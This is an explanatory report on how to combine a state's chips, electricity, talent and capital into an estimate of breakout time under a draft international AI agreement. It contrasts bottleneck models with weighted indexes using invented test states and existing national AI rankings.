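# Bottleneck and weighted-index models for combining national AI inputs into a breakout estimate

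## What a breakout estimate has to combine

A breakout estimate is a forecast of how long a state would need to build an AI system that an international agreement forbids. The breakout is the state's rush to build the system after it decides to stop complying, and the breakout time runs from that decision to the finished system. Both terms come from nuclear arms control. No agreement to limit the most advanced AI is in force, though researchers have drafted several. A state that signed one would still have computer chips, power stations, engineers and money, and a forecaster has to combine those national inputs into a single length of time.

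Two simple ways to combine a country's AI inputs into a breakout estimate are a bottleneck model and a weighted index, with a family of models between them. In a bottleneck model, the scarcest input determines the pace. A weighted index puts the inputs on a common scale, multiplies each by a weight and adds them, so plenty of one input makes up for a lack of another. The choice of model can change which countries look close to a forbidden system.

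### Breakout time and detection time

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would limit training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The United States and China would lead the coalition. Because they do not trust each other, Scher and colleagues expect every party to want assurance that the others have no secret projects.

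At best, that assurance means the other parties will have enough time to notice a violation and act on it before the forbidden system exists, not that nobody is able to cheat. They therefore compare breakout time with detection time. Suppose inspectors need four months to discover a breakout and governments need three more to respond. A breakout time of twelve months would leave five months to spare, but if it were six months, the response would come a month too late.

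*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) states this comparison as a formal condition. In its model, a leading country and a following country both freeze their AI capabilities, and the follower then secretly resumes work. The leader keeps its lead only if detecting the violation and restarting its own programme together take less time than the follower needs to catch up, or if the pause expires before the follower catches up. The follower's target is the leader's frozen capability rather than a treaty threshold, but the comparison is the same.

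Gan also finds that the available time shrinks as the pause continues. Compute in the model doubles every six months even while both countries comply, so a later breakout starts with more chips. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. An inspectorate that takes ten months to find a violation would be quick enough on the first day but too slow a year later. These figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not estimates for real countries. The downward trend is more robust than the exact figures because it follows from letting the stock of chips grow while the permitted capability stays fixed.

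Detection can deter a government without being certain. With the payoffs that Gan assumes, a 32 percent chance of discovery within twelve months is enough to make cheating unattractive, although a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. The monitoring needed for deterrence is inversely proportional to the time available for a response, so an analyst who estimates that time at twice its true length will ask for half the monitoring needed.

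Finke (2026) makes a similar calculation in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* to work out how much notice a state should have to give before it withdraws. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt site is twelve months. Finke recommends four months' notice. This calculation only has to estimate construction time because the scenario assumes the country already has the chips, and a full breakout estimate can't make that assumption.

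### The one-year target for Iran

The best-known precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. The White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon* defined breakout time as the time Iran would need to gather enough fissile material for one weapon. It put that time at two to three months before the deal and twelve months or more after it. Jon Wolfsthal, an Obama administration official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), wrote that negotiators wanted a year to give other countries enough time to organise a response.

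The calculation behind the target combined Iran's centrifuge capacity with its uranium stockpile. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020), analysts usually take 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as the amount for one bomb. They then work out how fast Iran could produce it from the type, efficiency and configuration of its centrifuges and the size and enrichment level of its stockpile. The deal restricted both, allowing Iran to enrich with 5,060 first-generation centrifuges and to hold 300 kilograms of uranium at 3.67 percent. Physics fixes the rate at which enriched uranium can substitute for centrifuge capacity. Enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the effort of enriching it to weapons grade, so a stockpile at 20 percent saves a great deal of centrifuge time. No comparable law fixes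 the rate at which AI inputs such as engineers and electricity can substitute for each other.

The Iranian figure was also narrower than many people assumed, because it covered only the time needed to produce the material for a bomb and left out the work of turning that material into a weapon. When the negotiations ended, US intelligence agencies thought this work would also take a year, but Iran could do it alongside enrichment, so the Congressional Research Service gives the total as about one year. The estimate also assumed that Iran would use its declared facilities, though the US government had long thought it more likely to use covert ones. Finally, the estimate measured Iran's capacity to break out and not its intent to do so. The Arms Control Association notes that Iran's breakout time fell from twelve months to between three and six by June 2020 without any sign that its leaders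 had decided to build a bomb.

President Trump announced the US exit from the deal in May 2018, and Iran then exceeded its limits one after another. By May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran would need "probably less than one week" to produce enough uranium for one bomb. Breakout time is still used as a measure, and one 2026 proposal would set the terms of an AI pause by a target breakout time.

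### What a frontier training run consumes

A state that breaks out of an AI agreement would probably need a frontier training run, the computation that produces a model at or near the best capability of its day. One example is the training of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that it took the equivalent of 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and $490 million. These estimates are very uncertain because they rest partly on vague public statements by xAI.

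Epoch AI lists the same run at about 5×10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the limit in the draft treaty. Developers have since done larger runs. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing figures from the New York Times, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 FLOP.

Chips come in many models, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* does this by dividing a chip's theoretical peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion per second. The result is a capacity, and the compute a run uses is capacity multiplied by time. A hundred thousand H100s running continuously would supply Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours in a little over 100 days. The conversion is rough because it counts only peak speed. Nvidia's H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links between chips, so a count in H100-equivalents overstates its performance.

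Electricity is measured in watts for the rate of supply and watt-hours for the total. Epoch AI multiplied the H100's maximum draw of 700 watts by 2.03 to include other computing hardware and by 1.2 to include cooling and power conversion, then took three quarters of the result because data centres seldom run at their peak. That gives about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, or roughly 130 megawatts for a hundred thousand chips. For a state in a hurry, the megawatts matter more than the gigawatt-hours, because however large its national grid is, it must deliver that power to the chips' site for the whole run.

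An estimate cannot drop either chips or power by converting one into the other at a fixed rate, because the rate changes over time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 0.2 gigawatts and about 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023, and 1.9 gigawatts and 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025. A gigawatt therefore supported roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 and 900,000 in 2025.

Researchers and engineers are harder to count. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs to AI, and add that people are needed to produce all three and to run the training process. The person or person-year is the natural unit but a poor one, because ten engineers who have already managed a training run across a hundred thousand chips may be worth more to the project than several hundred who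 have not.

Data and algorithms do not get a separate column here because it makes little sense to speak of a national stock of either. Sastry and colleagues describe them as easy to share, and one country's use of an algorithm does not stop another from using it. Much of what a state can do with them depends on the people it employs.

An estimate that lists money, chips and power as separate inputs partly counts the same thing twice, because most of the money pays for chips and power. Epoch AI calculated its $490 million estimate for Grok 4 in two ways, once from rental prices of about $2 per H100-hour and once from the depreciation of purchased chips plus the electricity bill. How much money a state needs also depends on what it already owns. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI lists, built for Anthropic and Amazon at New Carlisle, has capacity equal to about 700,000 H100s and cost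 $35 billion. Renting a share of such a site for three months would cost far less than building one. The state would also have to pay salaries and other costs. Of the roughly $9.7 billion that Anthropic spent in 2025, Epoch AI attributes $4.1 billion to compute for training and research.

These quantities have different units, so adding them gives a meaningless total. The sum of a hundred thousand chips, 130 megawatts, a thousand people and $490 million would change if someone wrote the power in kilowatts. Pricing everything in dollars would give the inputs a common unit, but a market price is what a willing seller charges a permitted buyer, and a state in breakout may find no willing sellers.

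### The final run and the experiments before it

The figures for Grok 4 cover the training of one model, but developers do a great deal of computing before that. Epoch AI separates the final training run, which produces the released version, from the experimental runs that prepare for it, often called "derisking runs". In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explains that a long run is so expensive that a company wants to be sure of its algorithms before it commits the compute.

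These preparations cost more than the run itself. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs took 9.6 percent of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, and 22.6 percent and 12.3 percent at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. OpenAI's budget was $5 billion, against $141 million and $216 million for the other two, so the pattern holds across very different scales.

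The compute cost in a breakout estimate could therefore be anywhere from the cost of one run to about ten times as much. The high end is probably too high for a state that wants a single system, since some of these companies' spending served other projects. A state can also save by copying methods that have already worked elsewhere, though Denain and Wu found mixed evidence of such savings. MiniMax, a follower, devoted a larger share of its spending to final runs than OpenAI did, but Z.ai, another follower, hardly differed from OpenAI. These shares are measured in dollars, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the gap between the final run and the total may be smaller in FLOP.

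### Coverage ratios and three invented states

A forecaster can remove the units by dividing the amount of each input that a state has by the amount the project needs. The result is the coverage ratio for that input. If the project needs 100,000 H100-equivalents and a state has 50,000, its coverage ratio for chips is 0.5. A ratio of 1.0 means the state has exactly enough.

The ratio's denominator can't be calculated until someone specifies the system, the schedule and the amount of experimentation. If the planners in this example allow 200 days for the run instead of 100, they need half as many chips, and the ratio for the same 50,000 chips rises to 1.0.

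Three invented states will serve as test cases from here on. All their ratios refer to the same project on the same schedule.

| State | Chips | Power | Talent | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eastland | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Southland | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Northland has more of every input than Southland, so any sensible method will put it ahead. It is harder to say whether Eastland is closer to breakout than Southland. Eastland has all the electricity the project needs, nearly all the researchers and engineers, and most of the money, but only a fifth of the chips, while Southland has half of everything.

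## The case for letting the scarcest input set the pace

A bottleneck model puts Southland well ahead of Eastland. Eastland's shortage of chips alone determines its score, so its electricity and researchers make no difference. Supporters of this approach argue that an AI project needs all its inputs at once, so a surplus of one is useless to a state that is short of another.

### Fixed proportions

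The formula for the model is:

output = min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, ..., xₙ/aₙ)

Here n is the number of inputs, x₁ is how much of the first input the state has, and a₁ is how much of it the whole project needs. Each fraction is a coverage ratio, and "min" means the smallest of them. Output is the share of the project that the state can complete on the planned schedule, so 1.0 means all of it.

Economists name the formula after Wassily Leontief, who in the 1930s founded the study of how industries use one another's products. *Resource competition and technological diversity* (Mustafin and Kantarbayeva, 2021) describes it as the simplest way to represent a manufacturing method that allows no substitution between the resources it consumes. For example, if a car needs four tyres and one steering wheel, a factory with 40 tyres and 6 steering wheels can build min(40/4, 6/1) = 6 cars, and extra tyres would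 not let it build more. Biologists have an equivalent rule called Liebig's law of the minimum, which dates from the 1820s and holds that the scarcest nutrient limits an organism's growth.

Leontief's original formula related rates of use to a rate of output, while a list of national inputs mixes rates, such as power, with stocks, such as money. A shortage of power slows a project from its first day, while a shortage of money lets it run at full speed until the money is gone. The formula gives the same score in both cases because either shortage limits how much of the project the state can finish.

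### Slack and the binding input

For the three invented states, the scores are simply the lowest ratios.

| State | Score | Binding input | Slack in chips | Slack in power | Slack in talent | Slack in capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | 0.6 | Power | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Southland | 0.5 | All four | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eastland | 0.2 | Chips | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The binding input is the one that sets the pace, so only more of it would raise the score. Slack is the part of any other input that the state has but cannot use. Eastland has all the electricity that the full project would need but only a fifth of the chips, so it can use only a fifth of that electricity, and the remaining 0.8 is slack. If Eastland doubled its electricity supply, its score would stay at 0.2 and its slack in electricity would rise to 1.8.

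If the project needs 100,000 H100-equivalents, a secret purchase of 50,000 would raise Eastland's chip ratio from 0.2 to 0.7. Its score would rise to 0.7 as well, moving it from last place to first, and money would then also limit the score. An inspectorate that trusted the model would therefore look for chips in Eastland and worry much less about new power stations there. In Northland it would watch the power stations, because extra electricity could raise the score from 0.6 to 0.8, while extra chips would add nothing.

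Southland has no slack in any of its four inputs, so adding more of just one, such as chips, would not help. To move closer to breakout, it would have to increase all four together.

### The weakest-link argument about AI

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, applied this reasoning to competition between the United States and China in *The Weakest Link*, written soon after the US government released its AI Action Plan in July 2025. ARI's central claim is that "AI systems are ultimately only as strong as their weakest input." It supports this by adding inputs one at a time. A country with chips but no energy cannot run its data centres. If it has chips and energy but no data, its models have nothing to learn from. If it has all three but no talent, nobody can build or deploy the systems. ARI compares the scarcest resource to a limiting reagent, the ingredient that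 runs out first and stops a chemical reaction.

ARI then argues that America's lead in chips is not enough, because China may lead in the other three inputs. American data centres used 184 to 231 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, against about 140 in China, but China's total electricity consumption is around double America's. American companies faced at least 47 copyright lawsuits over training data, while Chinese companies faced about five. ARI also cites a projection that China would produce 77,000 doctorates in science and engineering in 2025 and the United States roughly 40,000, though it notes that the United States still led in attracting elite AI researchers as of 2022.

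ARI concludes from this that the US government should try to lead in every input, through measures such as faster energy permits, data agreements with allies and easier immigration for researchers. It does not calculate a score, and its figures would not allow one because they compare China with the United States rather than comparing either country with what a project needs. If both countries have enough electricity for a training run, the size of China's grid does not affect which finishes first.

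The advice also doesn't follow directly from the minimum formula, which implies spending on the binding input alone. It makes sense if the binding input is likely to change, and ARI warns that energy, data and talent could become constraints if the government neglects them. That concern is reasonable in a long rivalry, but a breakout forecast covers a shorter period, and some of the evidence applies poorly to it. Copyright lawsuits would do little to delay a government that had just broken a treaty. ARI also mentions reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek could not release its R2 model for lack of compute, but what it lacked was compute to serve a mass public, which a state that wants one working system may not need to do.

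Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio (2025) make the claim more strongly in *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry*, writing that chips, energy, talent, capital and data "cannot compensate for each other but must all be present". They argue that if Taiwan's chip factories stopped work, abundant energy elsewhere would provide no production capacity, and that stockpiled chips would sit idle in a data centre without power.

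### Multiplied failures and weak links

Pirrone and colleagues take their theory from Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because low-cost rubber seals called O-rings malfunctioned at the launch-day temperature. Kremer argues that in many kinds of production, a mistake in any one task can likewise destroy most of the product's value.

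In Kremer's model, each worker has a quality between 0 and 1, the expected share of the product's value that survives that worker's task. Output depends on all the qualities multiplied together. If a project has ten tasks and a 95 percent chance of success at each, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60 percent (0.95^10). At 99 percent per task, it is about 90 percent, but with a hundred tasks it falls to 37 percent. In one of Kremer's examples, halving the quality of work in two tasks, machine maintenance and accounting, cuts output by 75 percent.

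Kremer also assumes that quantity cannot replace quality within a task, so two mediocre chefs cannot do the work of one good one. Experienced AI engineers may be just as hard to replace with a larger number of less experienced ones.

Kremer's O-ring model multiplies task qualities, whereas a bottleneck model takes the minimum. If two tasks have qualities of 0.9 and 0.5, the product is 0.45 and the minimum is 0.5. Improving the better task to 1.0 raises the product to 0.5 but leaves the minimum unchanged. An improvement to any task therefore helps in the O-ring model, while a bottleneck model rewards only an improvement to the binding input. The O-ring model does require fixed proportions of workers, since each task needs one, but capital can compensate for lower quality. Capital enters the formula separately, with diminishing returns, and if its exponent is one third, eight times as much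 capital makes up for halving the quality of one task.

In Kremer's account, a bottleneck does the most damage where producers cannot get the scarce input through trade. When McDonald's opened in Russia, it could not find good enough beef there and was not allowed to import any, so it arranged its own beef production. A state in breakout could face the same problem with chips, but a chip factory takes much longer to set up than a beef supply. Pirrone and colleagues estimate that a new leading-edge factory costs over $20 billion and takes three to five years to build.

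*Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (Jones 2010, final version 2011) studies the goods that industries buy from one another, such as electricity, transport and raw materials. Jones assumes that these goods are hard to swap, with an elasticity of substitution of one half. The elasticity measures how easily one input replaces another, and zero would mean fixed proportions. Jones points out that strengthening one or two links does not strengthen a chain that has several weak ones, which is the position Southland is in.

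But Jones also finds that an economy can strengthen a weak link by moving resources to it. For example, suppose a workshop has 100 workers and its product needs one part A and one part B. Each worker can make either four As or one B a day. If half the workers make each part, the workshop gets 200 As and 50 Bs, enough for 50 products. If it moves 30 workers from A to B, it gets 80 of each and can make 80 products. Output rises by 60 percent even though the product still needs one of each part.

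This kind of adjustment reduces the effect of a strict bottleneck. Jones simulates the income gap between a rich country like the United States and a poor one like China or India, using data on the productivity of their factories. Adding intermediate goods to the model multiplies the gap by 6.8 when the goods are used in almost fixed proportions, by 6.2 when the elasticity of substitution between them is one half, and by 5.5 when it is one. These are long-run results for economies in which workers and capital can move between industries. A state in breakout can reassign engineers and money, but it cannot use a power station in place of chips.

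### Necessary inputs and fixed proportions

The weakest-link argument works by setting an input to zero. A training run is impossible without electricity, chips, or people who know how to use the chips. This shows that each input is necessary, but not that a state with half the chips can complete only half the project, however much it has of everything else.

A rectangle with no width has no area, so width is necessary. But extra length can make up for less width, so a plot two metres wide and eight metres long has the same area as one that measures four by four. The Cobb-Douglas function, which economists use widely, raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. It likewise gives zero when any input is zero, but allows trade-offs between inputs when all of them are above zero.

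Pirrone and colleagues use this kind of multiplicative formula, even though they claim that the inputs cannot compensate for each other. They give each input's supply chain a strength between 0 and 1, and estimate about 0.15 for compute and 0.10 for energy. With their weights, halving the strength of compute while raising that of energy to 0.25 would leave the index unchanged. They accept that such trade-offs exist, citing China's use of plentiful energy to run larger, less efficient clusters of chips, but argue that the trade-offs are local and that output collapses once any input falls below a minimum threshold. That is plausible, but it is a much weaker claim than that inputs must be combined in fixed proportions, and it leaves open whether Eastland's 0.2 is below the threshold.

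Even a zero in such an index needs careful interpretation, because an input can score zero while developers still have it. When Pirrone and colleagues left out the measures they trusted least, the strength of energy came out at zero and the index reached its maximum vulnerability. The zero reflected AI's energy use growing faster than world energy production. The data came from autumn 2025, when the developers in the study were releasing new frontier models, so they clearly had electricity.

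A more recent model of weak links can give very different results from a bottleneck model. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) describes an economy in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one. Every task is then essential, and total output can never exceed the output of the scarcest task, even with an infinite amount of all the others. However, this ceiling depends on how the formula is scaled. With four inputs and an elasticity of one half, a state with exactly enough of everything would score only 0.25. Rescaling the formula so that this state scores 1.0 also raises the ceiling fourfold. Eastland could then score up to 0.8 with its present chips if it had unlimited power, talent and money, while the bottleneck model would still give it 0.2.

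The models disagree about partial shortages, which a breakout estimate usually has to deal with. The difference may not matter to someone trying to stop a project completely. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones notes that damaging a single link in a chain can be very costly. A coalition that could deny a state every chip would stop its training run under any of these models.

The amounts a project needs also depend on its design. A longer training run needs fewer chips for the same work, and a cluster of less efficient chips needs more electricity. Each design may need inputs in fixed proportions, but a state with several designs available can choose one that suits the inputs it has. Biologists have met a similar difficulty. In *Finding Liebig's law of the minimum*, Tang and Riley (2021) compared the law with data on algae and plants that were short of two nutrients at once, and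 found it less accurate than two alternative models. One of their objections is that the law can imply that an organism's chemical composition is fixed, when real organisms adapt.

### What can change during a short dash

A defender of the bottleneck model can accept that countries adapt to shortages and reply that adaptation takes time. A country short of chips could build factories or develop methods that need less compute over ten years, but in ten months it would have to work largely with the chips, power connections and engineers it already had, in roughly the proportions its existing designs require.

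Economists who study sudden shocks make the same assumption. *Global supply chains amplify economic costs of future extreme heat risk* (2024) uses Leontief's formula because heat stress tends to come in short periods, when firms cannot easily replace missing inputs. *Supply chains create global benefits from improved vaccine accessibility* (2023) uses it for epidemics for the same reason. The formula is a modeling assumption in both papers, and neither measures how fast firms adapt. They also describe their production models in nearly identical words, so they are probably better treated as one precedent than two.

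Another weakness of the comparison with a shock is that a government chooses when to break out, whereas a heatwave takes firms by surprise. The government could spend years beforehand adapting its software to the chips it has, or building power stations that an agreement on AI would probably permit. Much of the substitution may therefore have happened before the breakout begins. The defender's reply supports fixed proportions only if the forecaster takes them from the best design the state could have prepared for its own resources, which may differ considerably from how American companies train their models.

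The inputs also differ in how long they stay fixed. A new chip factory would come too late for a one-year dash, so a state that does not already make advanced chips has a nearly fixed supply of them, apart from any it smuggles or seizes. Construction times collected by Finke show that a data centre can be built in four to twelve months, so a shortage of suitable buildings might ease before the dash was over.

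The defence works best for states that already have nearly everything they need. Northland, at 0.6, might finish before it could find a way around its power shortage. Eastland's 0.2 suggests a much longer project, which would give it more chances to redesign the project, obtain more chips or find another way to use its spare electricity and talent. The lower the bottleneck score, the longer the predicted dash, and the less realistic it is to assume that the state won't get around its shortage.

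## The case for a weighted index

A state that is short of chips may be able to use its spare electricity, engineers and money to get around the shortage, if it has time. A weighted index counts these spare resources, which a bottleneck score ignores. Eastland, which comes last under the bottleneck model, moves ahead of Southland once its other three inputs count towards its score. Research centres at Stanford and Harvard both use weighted indexes to rank countries' AI strength.

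### Building the index

The first step is to choose indicators, the measurable quantities that stand for each input. Megawatts are an obvious indicator for power, but talent has no obvious indicator, so an index might use published papers, job postings or degree programmes.

The indicators come in different units, and normalisation puts them on a common scale. The European Commission's *10 Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators and Scoreboards* describes min-max scaling as a common method. It uses the lowest and highest values in the group of countries:

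normalised value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Suppose Northland has 90,000 H100-equivalents, Southland has 50,000 and Eastland has 20,000. The range is 70,000, so Northland scores 1, Southland scores 30,000/70,000, or 0.43, and Eastland scores 0. Eastland's zero means only that the other two have more chips. If a fourth state with 900,000 chips joined the comparison, Northland would drop from 1 to 0.08 and Southland from 0.43 to 0.03, though both would have as many chips as before.

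A breakout forecaster can avoid this by using coverage ratios, which compare each state with the project instead of with other states. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008), a standard guide, lists this as another kind of normalisation, which scores a country by its distance from a target. Its example target is the 8 percent emissions cut that the Kyoto Protocol set for members of the European Union.

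The last two steps are to set the weights and add:

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + ... + wₙrₙ

Here r₁ is the coverage ratio for the first input, w₁ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. With four equally weighted inputs, each weight is 0.25, so Eastland scores (0.2 + 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.7)/4 = 0.70.

| State | Weighted index, equal weights | Bottleneck score |
|---|---|---|
| Northland | 0.80 | 0.6 |
| Eastland | 0.70 | 0.2 |
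| Southland | 0.50 | 0.5 |

Southland gets the same score from both methods because it has no surplus of anything. Eastland gains half a point under the weighted index and overtakes it. This reversal doesn't require exactly equal weights. If the other three inputs share the remaining weight equally, Southland comes out ahead again only when chips get more than 55 percent of the total.

The OECD says most composite indicators use equal weights and warns that this can hide a lack of evidence for any particular set of weights. Equal weights can also count a quantity twice when two indicators measure it. Capital overlaps with chips and power in this way.

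### Weights as exchange rates

In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights sets the rate at which one input can substitute for the other, though it is natural to read each weight as a measure of importance. If chips have a weight of 0.4 and power has 0.2, a state that loses 0.1 of its chip coverage can restore its score by adding 0.2 of power coverage.

The difference matters when an input is essential. Suppose an analyst gives power half of the total weight because no training run can happen without electricity, and splits the rest equally among the other three inputs. Eastland's score rises from 0.70 to 0.80, while Northland's falls to 0.73. The analyst meant to make electricity indispensable, but the new weights let Eastland's electricity offset three times as large a chip shortage as before. Eastland now leads the ranking despite having the worst chip shortage.

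Compensability is the degree to which a high score on one input can make up for a low score on another. The OECD notes in its handbook that compensability is constant in a weighted sum. In such an index, a state with 90 percent of the chips it needs and a state with 5 percent can both offset a lost chip with the same amount of electricity. The OECD advises analysts who want weights to measure importance to use a method that allows no compensation.

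Some indexes add weighted scores but limit how far strong scores can offset a serious weakness. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) adds scores for AI policy, civil society engagement and enabling conditions, with weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. It then applies a separate penalty for documented misuse of AI by governments, so that strong results elsewhere cannot fully make up for the misuse. A breakout index could include a similar penalty for a severe shortage of chips, though its designer would have to justify the size of the penalty as well as the weights.

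### Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool

*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes an index that compares the level of activity, development and impact of AI technologies in 36 countries. It uses 42 indicators, grouped into eight pillars. The research pillar, for example, includes papers, citations, patents and notable AI models. The infrastructure pillar contains exports of semiconductor parts, the number of supercomputers, their computing capacity and internet speed, but no pillar includes a measure of electricity.

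The tool uses min-max scaling to score every indicator from 0 to 100, takes a weighted average within each pillar, and then takes a weighted average of the pillars. When one country is far ahead on an indicator, this scaling can give all the others low scores. Private investment in AI in 2023 was $67.22 billion in the United States and $7.76 billion in China. If the lowest country had close to none, China would score only about 12 out of 100 on that indicator despite ranking second in the world.

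Four senior members of the team that produces the index each gave every pillar and indicator a weight from 0 to 10, and the tool uses the median of their answers. Research and development received 28.6 percent of the total weight, the economy 22.9 percent, infrastructure 17.1 percent, and policy and governance 11.4 percent. Responsible AI, education and public opinion received 5.7 percent each, and diversity received 2.9 percent.

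These weights partly reflect data quality. Fattorini and colleagues call infrastructure critical but limited its weight because they lacked figures on data centres and similar matters. Three indicators have a weight of zero because fewer than 40 percent of the countries had data for them. This is sensible in a general comparison, where a heavy weight on a patchy indicator would distort the ranking, but a project needs its data centre even if no figures on it have been published.

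An indicator's share of the final score is its weight within its pillar multiplied by the pillar's weight. Supercomputing capacity makes up 27.03 percent of the infrastructure pillar and 4.6 percent of the final score. The yes-or-no indicator for having a national AI strategy makes up 38.46 percent of the policy pillar and 4.4 percent of the final score. Adopting a strategy can therefore raise a country's score almost as much as going from the lowest supercomputing capacity among the 36 countries to the highest.

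Users who disagree with the weights can change them with sliders. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), for instance, uses Stanford rankings that weight only research, talent and infrastructure, which is closer to what a breakout forecaster would want. A later revision added the talent pillar. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2025), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*, extended the data to 2024 and shortened the list of indicators. AI Spectrum India's *India Ranks Third in Global AI Vibrancy Index* reports that scoring now uses 23 indicators in seven pillars, with education, workforce and diversity merged into talent.

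Sliders change the weights in the index, but they can't stop one input from offsetting a shortage of another. A user who wanted to make sure that nothing could offset a shortage of chips would have to set every other weight to zero, which would reduce the index to a count of chips.

### The Belfer Center's AI index

Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues (2025), in *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index*, rank 25 countries in five technologies for Harvard's Belfer Center. The AI part of the index has eight pillars, with these weights:

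| Pillar | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Economic Resources | 20% | Private funding for AI |
| Human Capital | 20% | Number of AI publications |
| Algorithms | 15% | Number of notable machine-learning models |
| Computing Power | 15% | Number of ranked supercomputers |
| Data | 15% | Internet users and broadband per capita |
| Accuracy of Top Models | 10% | How often a country's leading models beat others in tests |
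| Global Player | 2.5% | Part played in summits, safety commitments and international initiatives |
| Regulatory | 2.5% | AI-related bills passed from 2016 to 2023 |

Funding and talent have the largest weights because Rosenbach and colleagues regard them as the foundation of any country's AI industry. They use min-max scaling and estimate missing figures from variables such as national income and population. They then multiply each pillar score by its weight and add the results to get a total out of 100. In their worked example, an imaginary country has a total of 6.10. It scores 0.06 for Computing Power, which contributes 0.9 points, and 0.54 for Global Player, the diplomacy pillar, which contributes 1.35 points even though it has only a sixth of Computing Power's weight.

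The table also shows how much talent can compensate for a lack of compute. Human Capital has a weight of 20 and Computing Power a weight of 15, so a gain of 0.3 in Human Capital makes up for a loss of 0.4 in Computing Power. A country level with the leader on every other pillar but last in supercomputers would still score 85 out of 100.

In physical units, the rate depends on the leading country as well as on the weights. Suppose the leader has 150 ranked supercomputers and 30,000 AI publications, and the lowest country has none of either. One supercomputer is then worth 15/150, or 0.1 points, the same as 150 publications. If the leader doubled its publications to 60,000, every other country would need 300 publications to make up for one supercomputer, although neither the weights nor the usefulness of machines and researchers had changed.

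Rosenbach and colleagues call publications an imperfect measure of human capital, since papers differ widely in quality and a growing share of breakthroughs happens in companies rather than universities. They also acknowledge that their supercomputer count does not capture a country's total computing resources or its capacity for AI in particular. They used it because most estimates of national AI compute cover only the United States and China.

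### What a weighted sum gets right

If states can trade one input for another at the rates set by the weights, a weighted sum can be exactly the right model, even for a project that needs its inputs in fixed proportions.

With equal weights, Eastland could trade 0.3 of its power coverage and 0.2 of its talent coverage for 0.5 of chip coverage. It would then have 0.7 coverage of every input, so its bottleneck score would equal its weighted index before the trade. For any state and any set of weights, the weighted sum of coverage ratios is the highest bottleneck score the state could reach by trading at the rates set by those weights.

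A government can make such trades by buying chips, hiring engineers abroad, or selling electricity and spending the proceeds on something else. Rosenbach and colleagues suggest that renting processors through cloud services could help India and Brazil, which have strong human capital and data but limited computing power. A government can also move its country's engineers from commercial products to the project, or take over private data centres. A bottleneck score based only on what the government itself owns would miss these options.

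Sellers may withdraw once a breakout begins, but a government can do much of its trading beforehand. An agreement that restricted chip sales from the start would block the trade Eastland needs most, though it might not affect the market for engineers. The argument is therefore better suited to a general forecast of what a state could assemble over several years than to an estimate of what it could do next month.

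Uncertainty about the project is another reason to count surpluses, because nobody knows exactly which methods a state would use several years from now. If new methods cut the number of chips needed by four fifths, Eastland would have enough chips, and capital would limit its bottleneck score to 0.7. Southland would stay at 0.5 because it would still have only half of the other inputs it needs. A forecaster who gave this a 60 percent chance would give both states an average bottleneck score of 0.5, and at any higher probability Eastland's average would be higher.

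Such a change is plausible. Rosenbach and colleagues write that the release of the Chinese models DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 in 2025 showed that America's lead might be less secure than people had assumed, and they point to China's progress in cheaper training. This argument supports giving some credit for surpluses, but it doesn't establish how much. Averaging the bottleneck scores for several possible projects gives a different formula from a fixed-weight sum, and Eastland's surplus power adds nothing to its score in any project where chips remain the binding input.

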